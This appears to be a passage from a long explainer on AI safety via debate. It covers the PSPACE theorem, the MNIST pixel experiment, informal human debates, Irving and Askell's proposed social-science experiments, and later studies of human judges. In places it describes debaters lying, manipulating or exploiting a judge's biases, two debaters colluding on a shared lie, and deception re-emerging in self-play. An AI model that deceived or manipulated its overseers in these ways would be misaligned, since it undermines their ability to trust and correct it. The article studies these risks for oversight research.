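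Now suppose Alice says that 300 is the size of the *largest* such group. She can show J her 300 people, but that doesn't rule out a group of 301 somewhere else. So J lets Bob reply. If a group of 301 exists, Bob will find it and win, and if he has nothing to show, Alice's claim stands. J still only looks up pairs of friends, but with one more move in the game it can settle a question that seems harder than anything in NP. In symbols, Alice is right if

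$$\exists x\ \forall y\ \ J(q, x, y) = 1$$

which means that for the question q there is some statement x such that, whatever Bob's reply y, J rules for Alice.

More moves let J settle harder questions. If the number of moves can grow with the length of the question (again as a fixed power of that length), J can settle every problem in PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

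| What J hears | Formula | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | J(q) | P | Is this number prime? |
| One statement | ∃x J(q, x) | NP | Do 300 users exist who are all friends? |
| A statement and a reply | ∃x ∀y J(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Is 300 the size of the largest such group? |
| Many alternating statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … J(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Can the first player force a win in Go with a limit on turns? |

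The paper proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem. By a textbook result, one can choose J and a number of moves so that the answer to q is yes exactly when the formula in the last row of the table is true. Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ ("there exists") and Bob chooses those marked ∀ ("for all"). If the formula is true, Alice has a winning move at the start and another after anything Bob says. If it is false, Bob has a winning reply to anything Alice says. So when both play perfectly, Alice wins if the answer is yes and Bob wins if it is no.

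The reduction relies mostly on a textbook result that Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, traces to a 1981 paper by Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer. Fortnow describes it as a game in which two players take turns writing down bits and a fast judge picks the winner. A footnote in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Debate is efficient with your time*, sketches why the result holds. A computer with 100 bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so it must finish within 2¹⁰⁰ steps or loop forever. Suppose Alice says that it finishes with the answer yes. She writes down what its memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half of the run he disputes. She then writes down the state in the middle of that half, and so on. After about 100 halvings, they disagree about a single step, which J can check.

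### Counting the primes below 16

As a small example of halving, suppose Alice says there are 7 primes below 16, when there are only 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to 7. Bob then picks the half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
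| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 below 8, and 3 from 8 to 15 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 from 12 to 13, and 1 from 14 to 15 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, and 15 is | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge now tests whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Bob wins.

Splitting her 7 differently wouldn't have helped Alice. If two parts add up to a wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong, so Bob can always find a wrong part to dispute at each split. If Alice had truthfully said 6, all her later figures could have been true as well, and Bob would have ended up disputing a correct statement about one number.

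The judge did four additions and tested one number. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, it would do about 100 additions and still test only one number. Testing every number in that range is infeasible, and the best method Irving and colleagues knew of in 2018 would take roughly 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) steps.

A judge can sometimes read even less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse a form of debate called cross-examination, in which Alice writes out an entire calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If the calculation has about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 20 bits to locate that step and three more to check it. For every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Like the 2018 theorem, this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

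Halving works less well when chance is involved. Suppose Alice reports the result of a long simulation with randomness in each step. She can choose the random outcomes herself, so that each step looks plausible but the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. If she says that a coin came up heads 100 times in a row, Bob can't point to any single toss as impossible. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

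### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob had to know how many primes there are in the upper half to know that Alice's error was there. If he couldn't count them, he would have to guess which half contained the error each time, and Alice could put it in only one. His chance of guessing right through four halvings would be 1 in 16. Through 100 halvings, it would be about 1 in 10³⁰, and Alice's false total would almost certainly win. Later work, such as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), looks for versions of the game that an honest debater can win with limited computation.

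Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect any practical AI to solve everything in PSPACE. They take from it the idea that a weak judge needn't limit a strong model. In theory, the limits come from the model and how well developers can train it.

Training is a separate difficulty, because models may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. The paper describes one way self-play could go wrong. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose. Then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Developers can sometimes prevent such cycles by having the model also play against its earlier versions.

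Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study what debaters can learn from verdicts alone when they don't know in advance how the judge decides. They construct cases where two opponents trying to beat each other never learn the right answers, but two cooperating debaters, who choose arguments to find out how the judge decides, make only a fixed number of mistakes. This is a difficulty for debate, which depends on the debaters being opponents.

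The 2018 theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a learner's error rate can fall to the rate of wrong labels. But Lechner and colleagues prove that in debate, a few wrong verdicts can cause several times as many wrong answers, and more training may not bring the error rate down to the rate of wrong verdicts. Their proof covers worst cases, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in real training.

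A judge may also have to rule on things they don't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree about only one small inference. The judge may not know what a "forgetful functor" is, but can still see whether a conclusion about one follows from statements that both debaters accept. Alice can't keep moving her objection to another line, because she said where the *first* mistake was. The researchers expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and wrote that only experiments could show whether people can judge such disputes reliably.

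### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The paper's one formal experiment used pictures because language models in 2018 were too weak to debate. The pictures were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The debaters saw the whole digit, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed.

The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time with 6 such pixels and 48.2 per cent with 4. In the debates, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing a pixel, and the winner was the player whose digit the judge rated more likely. In one game the digit was a 5 and the liar called it a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 also has, and the honest player answered with pixels at the top right, where most sixes have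 no stroke.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures are the share of games the honest player won. For the last column, the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each picture and counted the game as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The honest player did well even under this strict rule. Making the liar commit to one digit accounted for about half of the gain over random pixels in the 6-pixel game and more than two-thirds in the 4-pixel game. A liar who doesn't have to commit can wait to see which pixels are revealed and then choose a digit that fits them.

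The result shows that a judge who sees very little can do much better with evidence chosen by two opponents, one of them lying, than with evidence chosen at random. In OpenAI's post on the paper, the researchers suggest that a picture is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly support the truth than a lie. That may be truer of some digits than others. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, perhaps because the honest player couldn't reveal a black pixel to show that part of an 8 was missing.

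The experiment gives no evidence about people. The judge was a network trained on correctly labelled digits, so it had no wishes or prejudices for a debater to exploit. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them, whereas a person listening to an argument can be lied to. The experiment also didn't test whether training produces good debaters, because the debaters were search programs that could try thousands of continuations on the judge before each move.

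OpenAI's staff also played a similar game among themselves, with photographs of cats and dogs. Two players saw the photograph and argued in ordinary language in front of a judge who couldn't see it. Each player could reveal one pixel to the judge. In a typical game, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle she has drawn contains the cat's green eye. Bob has to account for the green, so he says it is a blade of grass next to a dog. Alice replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. One pixel each is enough to keep both players honest about colours, because either can expose a false claim by revealing the pixel in question. Revealing a pixel doesn't help when they agree about every colour but disagree about what the shape is. The honest player tended to win, but the games were informal and no scores were published. Proper tests of human judges came later.

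### How debate differs from amplification

Both methods rely on a large tree that nobody writes out in full. In amplification, H splits a question and copies of X answer the parts. In debate, the opponent picks which part of an answer to examine, and the debater who gave the answer has to defend it.

| | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the subquestions? | H, or the network that imitates H | The opposing debater |
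| Who answers them? | Copies of X | The debater whose claim is under attack |
| What does the model train to do? | Match the team's answer to each question, or earn a good rating from the team | Win the debate as a whole |
| How many branches does it explore? | Every subquestion that H asks | One |

In theory, the two methods can handle equally hard questions. Computer scientists can define PSPACE by games between two opponents, as in the theorem, or by questions that keep splitting into smaller ones, as in amplification. But a debate can be much shorter. Suppose there are 1,000 possible holiday destinations and H can compare only two at a time. Amplification then needs about ten levels of subquestions to find the best one, like the rounds of a knockout tournament. In a debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if he can, and H compares only those two.

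Debate also depends less on human imagination than amplification does. If the strongest objection to Alice's transit design is that some riders can't climb stairs, Bob has a reason to raise it, whereas amplification may miss it unless H thinks to ask. Irving and colleagues see this as an apparent advantage, because debate could work even when no human could think of the question that exposes a flaw. The judge still has to recognise that the objection matters.

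A drawback of debate is that developers have to train a model to be convincing. The paper discusses this worry in a section titled "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" but doesn't fully dispel it. If developers instead rewarded both debaters whenever both were honest, the two could agree on the same lie and both collect the reward, because nobody has an independent measure of honesty. Bob therefore has to gain from exposing Alice. The researchers also propose keeping statements short, so that a debater would need several turns to manipulate the judge. The opponent could then point out the attempt between turns, provided it notices in time.

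Amplification also rewards X for being convincing when the team rates X's answers instead of supplying answers to copy. Developers can make the two methods even more alike by training the questioning part of amplification to catch X in inconsistencies, as an opponent would, or by training debaters partly on statements written by people.

Debate is also easier to try out with human volunteers, because it takes only two debaters and a judge. Barnes pointed out that a tree with 30 subquestions takes 30 people, since each person must work on one part of the problem without having seen any other.

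## What did Irving and Askell argue, and what did they propose to test?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued for testing debate on people. Both worked at OpenAI, and Amanda Askell had come from philosophy. They argued that methods such as debate depend on human judgement, that nobody knew whether human judgement was good enough, and that researchers couldn't find out from the machine-learning experiments of the time. They proposed starting with experiments in which people played every role, including the AI systems.

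### Why it isn't enough to ask people what they want

Irving and Askell start from the premise that human values are too complex to write down as rules. In a 2018 talk, Askell gave the example of the rule "do not harm someone needlessly". Pushing someone over while shaking their hand breaks it, but pushing them to the ground to save them from a car doesn't. People see the difference at once, but a program would have to detect harm and account for every circumstance that justifies it.

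Developers can instead ask people about a large number of particular cases and train a model on their answers. Irving and Askell give four reasons why those answers may be wrong:

1. **Bias.** People often judge quickly, by rules of thumb, and favour their own group. Wording also matters. According to OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the post that announced the paper, people's view of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question contains the word "morally".
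2. **Missing knowledge.** To say whether an injury was the result of malpractice, a person may need to know a lot of medicine and law. Some questions need more expertise than any one person has.
3. **Limited capacity.** Nobody can work out the best design for a transit system in their head.
4. **Local standards.** In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. One community may expect at least half, and another may expect something else. Researchers can learn the local standard by asking earlier players how much a trustee should return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return.

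Irving and Askell believe that a right answer still exists in such cases. They suggest defining it as the answer a person would give after someone had pointed out their biases, with access to all the world's knowledge and as much time to think as they liked. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy. An aligned AI, on this definition, acts on the answers people would give under those conditions.

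Nobody can carry out that procedure, so developers need to approximate it. Debate and amplification both try to do this by learning from people's reasoning as well as their verdicts. Askell pointed out that this could also greatly reduce the number of questions developers need to ask. An AI that learns *why* people would rather eat an omelette than 1,000 hot dogs (there is a limit to how much anyone wants at one meal) can predict their answers to many similar questions.

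A debater wins by convincing the judge, so if bad arguments convince the judge, training will produce them. Whether people judge well enough is a question about human psychology, and Irving and Askell conclude that only experiments can answer it.

### The threshold model

Irving and Askell expect debate to magnify the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. One of their examples is a study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés. Identical résumés got significantly fewer replies when the name sounded African American. Suppose two AI systems debate whether an employer should call back a candidate with such a name. If the judge is biased but willing to correct the bias, a debater can win by showing that the case against the candidate rests on the name. But if the judge welcomes arguments that confirm the bias,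 the winning strategy is to supply them.

This suggests a threshold of ability above which a judge reaches better answers with debate than without it, and below which debate makes the judge worse. Askell described the threshold as one of "rationality and goodness", because a judge has to want to be corrected as well as be able to follow the correction.

A result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 has the same shape. Irving and Askell mention it when they discuss panels of judges. If 11 judges vote independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

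$$P = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{11-k}$$

| Each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |

In Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote of many judges is very accurate if each judge is right slightly more than 50 per cent of the time, and very inaccurate if each is right slightly less often. Nobody has derived an equivalent threshold for debate, where arguments rather than votes magnify the judges' strengths or weaknesses.

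The theorem also assumes that judges err independently. But judges who see the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, and so do copies of one model. Some evidence is so misleading that most people who see it do worse than chance. Suppose judges are right 70 per cent of the time on four-fifths of questions, but only 20 per cent of the time on the remaining fifth, where the evidence is misleading. Their average is still 60 per cent. A panel of 11 would be right on 92 per cent of the ordinary questions and about 1 per cent of the misleading ones, or 74 per cent overall. No panel of such judges, however large, could get above 80 per cent.

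This is a bigger problem for debate than for a court, because everyone on a panel reads the same transcript and the debaters decide what goes into it. A debater trained to win has a strong incentive to turn an ordinary question into a misleading one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* lists pooling correlated evidence as a problem debate has yet to solve.

Irving and Askell call the threshold model "only intuition". There may be a wide range of judges for whom debate neither clearly helps nor hurts. The threshold may also differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. And if there is a threshold, Irving and Askell don't know whether people are above or below it.

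Later theoretical work tries to make debate safe with judges who are sometimes reliably wrong. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, assumes that a human judge H errs on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[\,H(x)\ \text{is wrong}\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here μ is the range of questions over which researchers count the errors. In the proposed game, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may overwrite H's answers to as many as a share ε of the questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many human errors. An argument might survive if several independent reasons support it, but could easily fail if it depends on one human verdict.

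The hard part is choosing μ. People may be wrong about only 1 in 100 of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could steer every dispute towards strange questions within that 1 per cent. A reader also asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. The reply suggested comparing ordinary judges with larger teams of experts who have more time, or raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lowering it a little. It admitted that the second method sets the margin by what is competitive instead of what is safe.

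### Putting people in the place of AI

Language models in 2019 couldn't hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell suggested that two people debate in front of a third. Researchers who study how people use computers have long done something similar in "Wizard of Oz" experiments, where a hidden person plays the part of the machine, though the debaters wouldn't need to be hidden.

Each experiment would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Honest debaters might beat beginners but lose to practised liars. Researchers therefore have to find or train strong debaters before they can evaluate the judge, and may have to do so again whenever they change the task.

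A suitable task has to meet several conditions:

- The researchers know the right answer, and the judge doesn't.
- At least one wrong answer sounds plausible.
- The debaters know more than the judge.
- A complete proof is too long for the debate. Otherwise the honest debater could simply write it out.
- The judge can check some of the facts. It would be useless to debate the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw.
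- The liar doesn't give the game away through tone of voice, eye contact or a long pause to think something up.

The experiments also need enough questions and volunteers for reliable statistics. Ideally, some tasks would involve known biases, and some would resemble the work that people want AI to do.

Meeting all these conditions at once is hard. Psychologists have documented biases in how people choose between, for example, $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with a 40 per cent chance and $3 otherwise. Such choices may be too simple for a useful debate, because a debater may be able to settle the matter in one line by calculating that the gamble pays $2.20 on average. Richer subjects need experts, who are expensive and may be poor liars, since most fields train people only to tell the truth.

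### Three informal debates

OpenAI's staff tried out the idea on a small scale. In one round of the game with photographs of cats and dogs, where each debater could reveal a single pixel, the picture showed a puppy. The honest player, Red, drew a box around a long, floppy ear. Blue drew a smaller box around part of the same ear, which looked pointed, and said it belonged to a cat. Red replied that a cat's head would then be where there was only brick. Blue said the ear was sticking out from behind the bricks. Red showed that there was no edge where the bricks should have covered the ear, and Blue resigned.

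A judge could easily spoil such games by asking each player to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible. A liar would have to invent details quickly, while an honest player would only have to look. This trick wouldn't work against an AI that can invent details as fast as it can report them.

The next attempt went badly. Two experts debated whether the complexity class P is probably equal to BPP, its counterpart for programs that can make random choices. They could point the judge to short excerpts from mathematical definitions on Wikipedia. To avoid giving away who was lying, they wrote the transcript with little input from the layperson in the room, then showed it to several other laypeople. Even the layperson who had been present believed the liar.

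Irving, who had played the honest expert, said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that near the start the judge had misunderstood his explanation of the question. Because the judge said so little, Irving never noticed, and for the rest of the debate he seemed to be defending a harder position than he was.

In the third debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. It concerned boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. Red, who was lying, said a quantum computer could solve this in roughly N² steps for N inputs, or 10,000 steps for 100 inputs. Blue said the number of steps almost certainly grows exponentially. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be false.

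Red described an invented algorithm, and Blue struggled at first. Blue overlooked one of its steps, conceded a point, and said that knowing exactly what to dispute would take a full calculation. The judge admitted that much of the discussion was "over my head". The debate turned in Blue's favour when Red committed to an exact description of how the algorithm changes two numbers called amplitudes. Each step takes a small amount from one amplitude and adds it to the other.

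The square of an amplitude is the probability of an outcome, and Blue used the one permitted quotation to show that these probabilities must add up to 1. Amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 meet this condition, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If 0.1 moves from the larger to the smaller, both become 0.7, and the squares add up to 0.98. Red answered that a measurement after each step would correct the total. Blue replied that the laws of physics also have to hold before the measurement. The debate then reached its 3,000-word limit. The judge and everyone who later read the transcript correctly picked Blue.

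The debaters did narrow their dispute to a sum that a layperson can check, but this was only one debate. Later readers could see the first judge's questions, which may have influenced their verdicts. The judge also became suspicious when Red argued that intuitions about physics are unreliable, reasoning that an expert with a good argument would have offered something better. That inference relies on how people behave and might not work on an AI. Irving and Askell say that readers shouldn't treat the transcripts as data. Askell thought people seemed to move in the right direction, but said "we don't really have enough data to say for sure".

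The two expert debates support letting the judge speak, since a silent judge allowed a simple misunderstanding to decide the result. But a judge who talks more also reveals biases that the debaters could exploit. Irving still wanted experiments to give the debaters as much information as possible. He said that if debate is safe only while the AI knows little about its judge, perhaps nobody should use it.

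### Can researchers find or train "superjudges"?

If ordinary people fall below the threshold, some people may still be above it. Irving and Askell draw a comparison with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years and did better still in teams. A short course in probability also improved ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still measurable one to two years later. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" of debates in the same way. They listed seven questions for social scientists:

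1. How well do people judge debates without training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without knowing the right answers?
3. Does a person who judges well in one subject also judge well in others?
4. What kind of training helps?
5. Which questions do people answer best, and how should researchers word them?
6. Would it help to restrict debaters, for example to calm statements of fact?
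7. Do groups judge better than individuals, and should they vote or talk it over first?

Tetlock could identify good forecasters because events eventually showed which forecasts were right. Debate is meant for questions where nobody has the answer, so researchers would have to choose their superjudges on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Expertise often doesn't carry over, and although Irving and Askell think that the ability to evaluate arguments might, they cite no direct evidence.

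Irving and Askell also couldn't rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of judges for up to tens of millions of short interactions. When someone in Askell's audience asked how OpenAI would keep out internet trolls, she said the judges would be vetted and trained. Collecting more data wouldn't make up for a dishonest or badly biased judge. But a test for good judgement can end up selecting people who share the testers' opinions.

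### When people still disagree

Irving and Askell don't expect even perfect reflection to end all disagreement. Where disagreement remains, they want the AI to choose something that is reasonable on every view or to leave the decision to people. They recognise that delay is sometimes impossible, as when a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve left or right. But they believe that in the long run doing nothing is usually a safe alternative, because it leaves the world as it would have been without a powerful AI.

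On the podcast, Irving called this "a very strong assumption about the world", though he thought it was true. The interviewer replied that it holds only if people coordinate. If one company's AI waits for further discussion while a rival's goes ahead, the world still gets powerful AI, and the cautious company has left the decision to its rival.

Reflective equilibrium is an uncertain target even for one person. Philosophers use the term for a method John Rawls described in 1971, in which a person compares their judgements about cases with general principles and revises either until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the pure form of the method "impossibly demanding", since it requires people to consider every plausible principle and all the arguments for it. Philosophers also disagree about how much weight a person's starting judgements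 should keep. In the most radical version, a person may adopt a moral outlook they would once have rejected. If so, where they end up may depend on which arguments they meet and in what order, and in a debate the debaters choose the arguments.

The idea can be made precise. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun formally model an agent that adjusts its commitments and a theory that organises them. Their model is meant to show that philosophers can state the method consistently, not that real people would settle on one answer.

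Irving and Askell share the doubt, saying it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for humans, whose moral judgements come from a messy mix of emotion, intuition and reasoning. They argue that debate doesn't need the concept, because two debaters can try to convince a judge who relies on intuition. Debate can still be run this way, but a win means less, because if the judge has no settled view to discover, the winning answer can't be evidence of one.

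With more than one person, the order of reflection and voting also matters. Irving described a standard puzzle about voting on connected questions. Suppose three people agree that a city should build a tram line only if it is both useful and affordable:

| | Is it useful? | Is it affordable? | Should the city build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second voter | Yes | No | No |
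| Third voter | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent but the majority isn't, so a debate in which people vote on each small step could reach a different result from one in which they vote only on the final answer. The alternative is to let each person reflect fully before anyone votes, but Irving worried that the result could be disastrous if it relied on the wrong person. He expected the solution to combine the two, but didn't know what that would look like.

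The 2019 paper sets this problem aside and discusses the values of a single person, on the grounds that even this case is hard. A social scientist commenting on the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI on why we need social scientists* thought this missed the main issue, because averaging answers from different cultures might produce a result that represents none of them. The commenter also compared a trained debater to a program that predicts how courts will rule. Such a program could train a self-driving car to crash in whichever way costs its insurer least, which would match local morality only by coincidence.

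The first criticism is partly unfair, because Irving and Askell say that values vary across cultures and that no learned model will suit everyone. They recommend caution and further discussion, but offer no way to decide whose judgement should count when people disagree. Experiments that show who follows an argument well can't settle that question. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats it as the central issue and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost.

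### How far results from people carry over to AI

Irving and Askell were most worried that an experiment would make a method that doesn't work look as if it does. Human debaters may lie badly because they dislike lying or have had little practice. The honest side would then win for a reason that doesn't apply to an AI trained on millions of debates. Later researchers tried to reduce this problem by using skilled debaters. A talk titled *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment in which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. Competitive debaters are used to arguing for positions they don't hold, but they haven't spent years searching for the weaknesses of one kind of judge.

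For this reason, Irving and Askell thought a failure might be easier to believe than a success. If people can't spot human liars, they will probably do worse against stronger AI liars. This isn't certain, because the honest AI would be stronger too, and might explain a difficult point better than any human expert. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion compared the plan to experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade a gatekeeper to release it. Yudkowsky only wanted to show that a class of safety measures was inadequate, while Irving and Askell also hoped to learn which form of debate works best.

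Irving and Askell thought comparisons between debate formats might carry over to AI even if the exact success rates didn't. If judges do better with format A than format B in debates between people, developers could choose A for AI debaters. The same commenter doubted this because an AI has different strengths from a person, so the best format for human debaters may not be the best for AI debaters.

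Irving and Askell were also hopeful because developers can train judges, replace them or avoid questions they answer badly, while most social scientists study people as they are. Another reason was that the experiments only had to produce a short list of methods for developers to test once the AI systems were ready, rather than identify the best one.

Models can now debate in natural language, which Irving and Askell described in 2019 as "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems". *Arguing for the truth*, an account of one debate experiment, also describes earlier work at Anthropic in which models at the level of Claude 2 debated questions about a hidden passage. Researchers no longer need people to play the debaters in an ordinary debate, so they can study the lies that models actually tell. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda inspired partly by the 2019 paper, still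 recommends human stand-ins for methods that models can't yet carry out.

Human judges are still needed, and progress on studying them has been slower. OpenAI planned to hire social scientists and helped to organise a workshop at Stanford. Later in 2019, Irving worked with Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on human evaluation of expert answers, as described in *Writeup*. But *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), which Irving co-wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, still describes the human judgements behind AI training as "strikingly under-examined". It lists five weaknesses in human supervision: biased judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work.

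Many of the questions the AI Security Institute wants to fund research on are more specific versions of the seven questions from 2019. They include whether a judge's verdict should count for more when the judge is confident, whether discussion before a vote improves it, and whether extra time helps enough to make up for the smaller number of verdicts. The Alignment Project, the fund behind this agenda, has more than £15 million for research on alignment and on keeping AI under control.

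Irving and Askell also expected findings about people to last because, as they wrote, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues question whether humans will stay the same. They point out that new technologies have changed people's values many times, and ask how alignment should deal with values that change through contact with AI. If values do change in this way, researchers will have to keep testing human judges as well as AI systems.

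## How well do people judge AI debates?

Since 2022, researchers have studied Irving and Askell's question by having people, or AI models standing in for them, judge debates where the researchers already knew the right answer. Debate has helped most when the debaters could read something that the judge could not. The results were weaker when judges could see everything the debaters could or already had opinions, and they depend heavily on what researchers compare debate with.

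### A story the judge hasn't read

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write convincing arguments for the right answer to a question and for a wrong one. People who had not read the whole text then read both arguments and chose an answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

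*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with longer debates and practised debaters. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 27,700 characters, which the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine, so the two debaters together could quote at most about 1.8 per cent of the story in a round. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

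Judges competed for the best average score under this rule:

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Judges get the best average score by reporting their honest probabilities. A judge who is 80 per cent sure, and is right 80 per cent of the time when that sure, scores −0.72 on average. At 90 per cent, the average is −0.47. That improvement offsets the penalty for about five extra rounds.

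Judges picked the right answer in 84 per cent of debates. The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser, whom the researchers assign the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. Judges were right in 74 per cent of consultancies, although these sessions were longer and revealed more of the story.

In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In 52 per cent of the consultancy errors, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser would probably do more often. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate's advantage to grow as AI improves. They found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 played the experts, perhaps because the model was not yet good enough at arguing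 or deceiving.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI debaters on the same kind of question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers' system kept one. Human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy and beat AI judges in every format. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, the opposite of what critics of debate fear. In this task, though, persuading the judge depends largely on finding good quotations, and the story usually contains better quotations for the correct answer.

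Debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can read the passage too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this to mean that some of debate's benefit comes from retrieving evidence rather than from checking arguments better. That part of the benefit may not carry over to the hard questions debate is meant for, which may have no hidden passage to quote.

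### What to compare debate with

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the experiments to mathematics, programming, logic and questions that combine text and images, with weak AI models judging stronger ones. The judge could often see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate in Kenton's study did little better than letting the judge answer directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model.

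The same debates can look good against one baseline and poor against another. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, and a person believes whatever it argues. If researchers make the model defend a wrong answer half the time, the person is right 50 per cent of the time. If the model argues for its own answer, the person is right 90 per cent of the time. A debate that brings people to 75 per cent accuracy beats the first baseline by 25 points and falls short of the second by 15.

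Michael and colleagues chose the first arrangement as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It shows how people cope with an adviser who often misleads them. The second arrangement, open consultancy, tests whether debate improves on the advice of a model that is already mostly honest. It also avoids making debate look good only because the adviser had to defend something it would never have said.

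Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, show how hard the second baseline is to beat. They gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions and let them consult GPT-3.5. People who only chatted with the model were right 69 per cent of the time, and those who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73 per cent of the time. The model alone scored 75 per cent, so people who read the arguments did about as well as if they had copied its answer every time.

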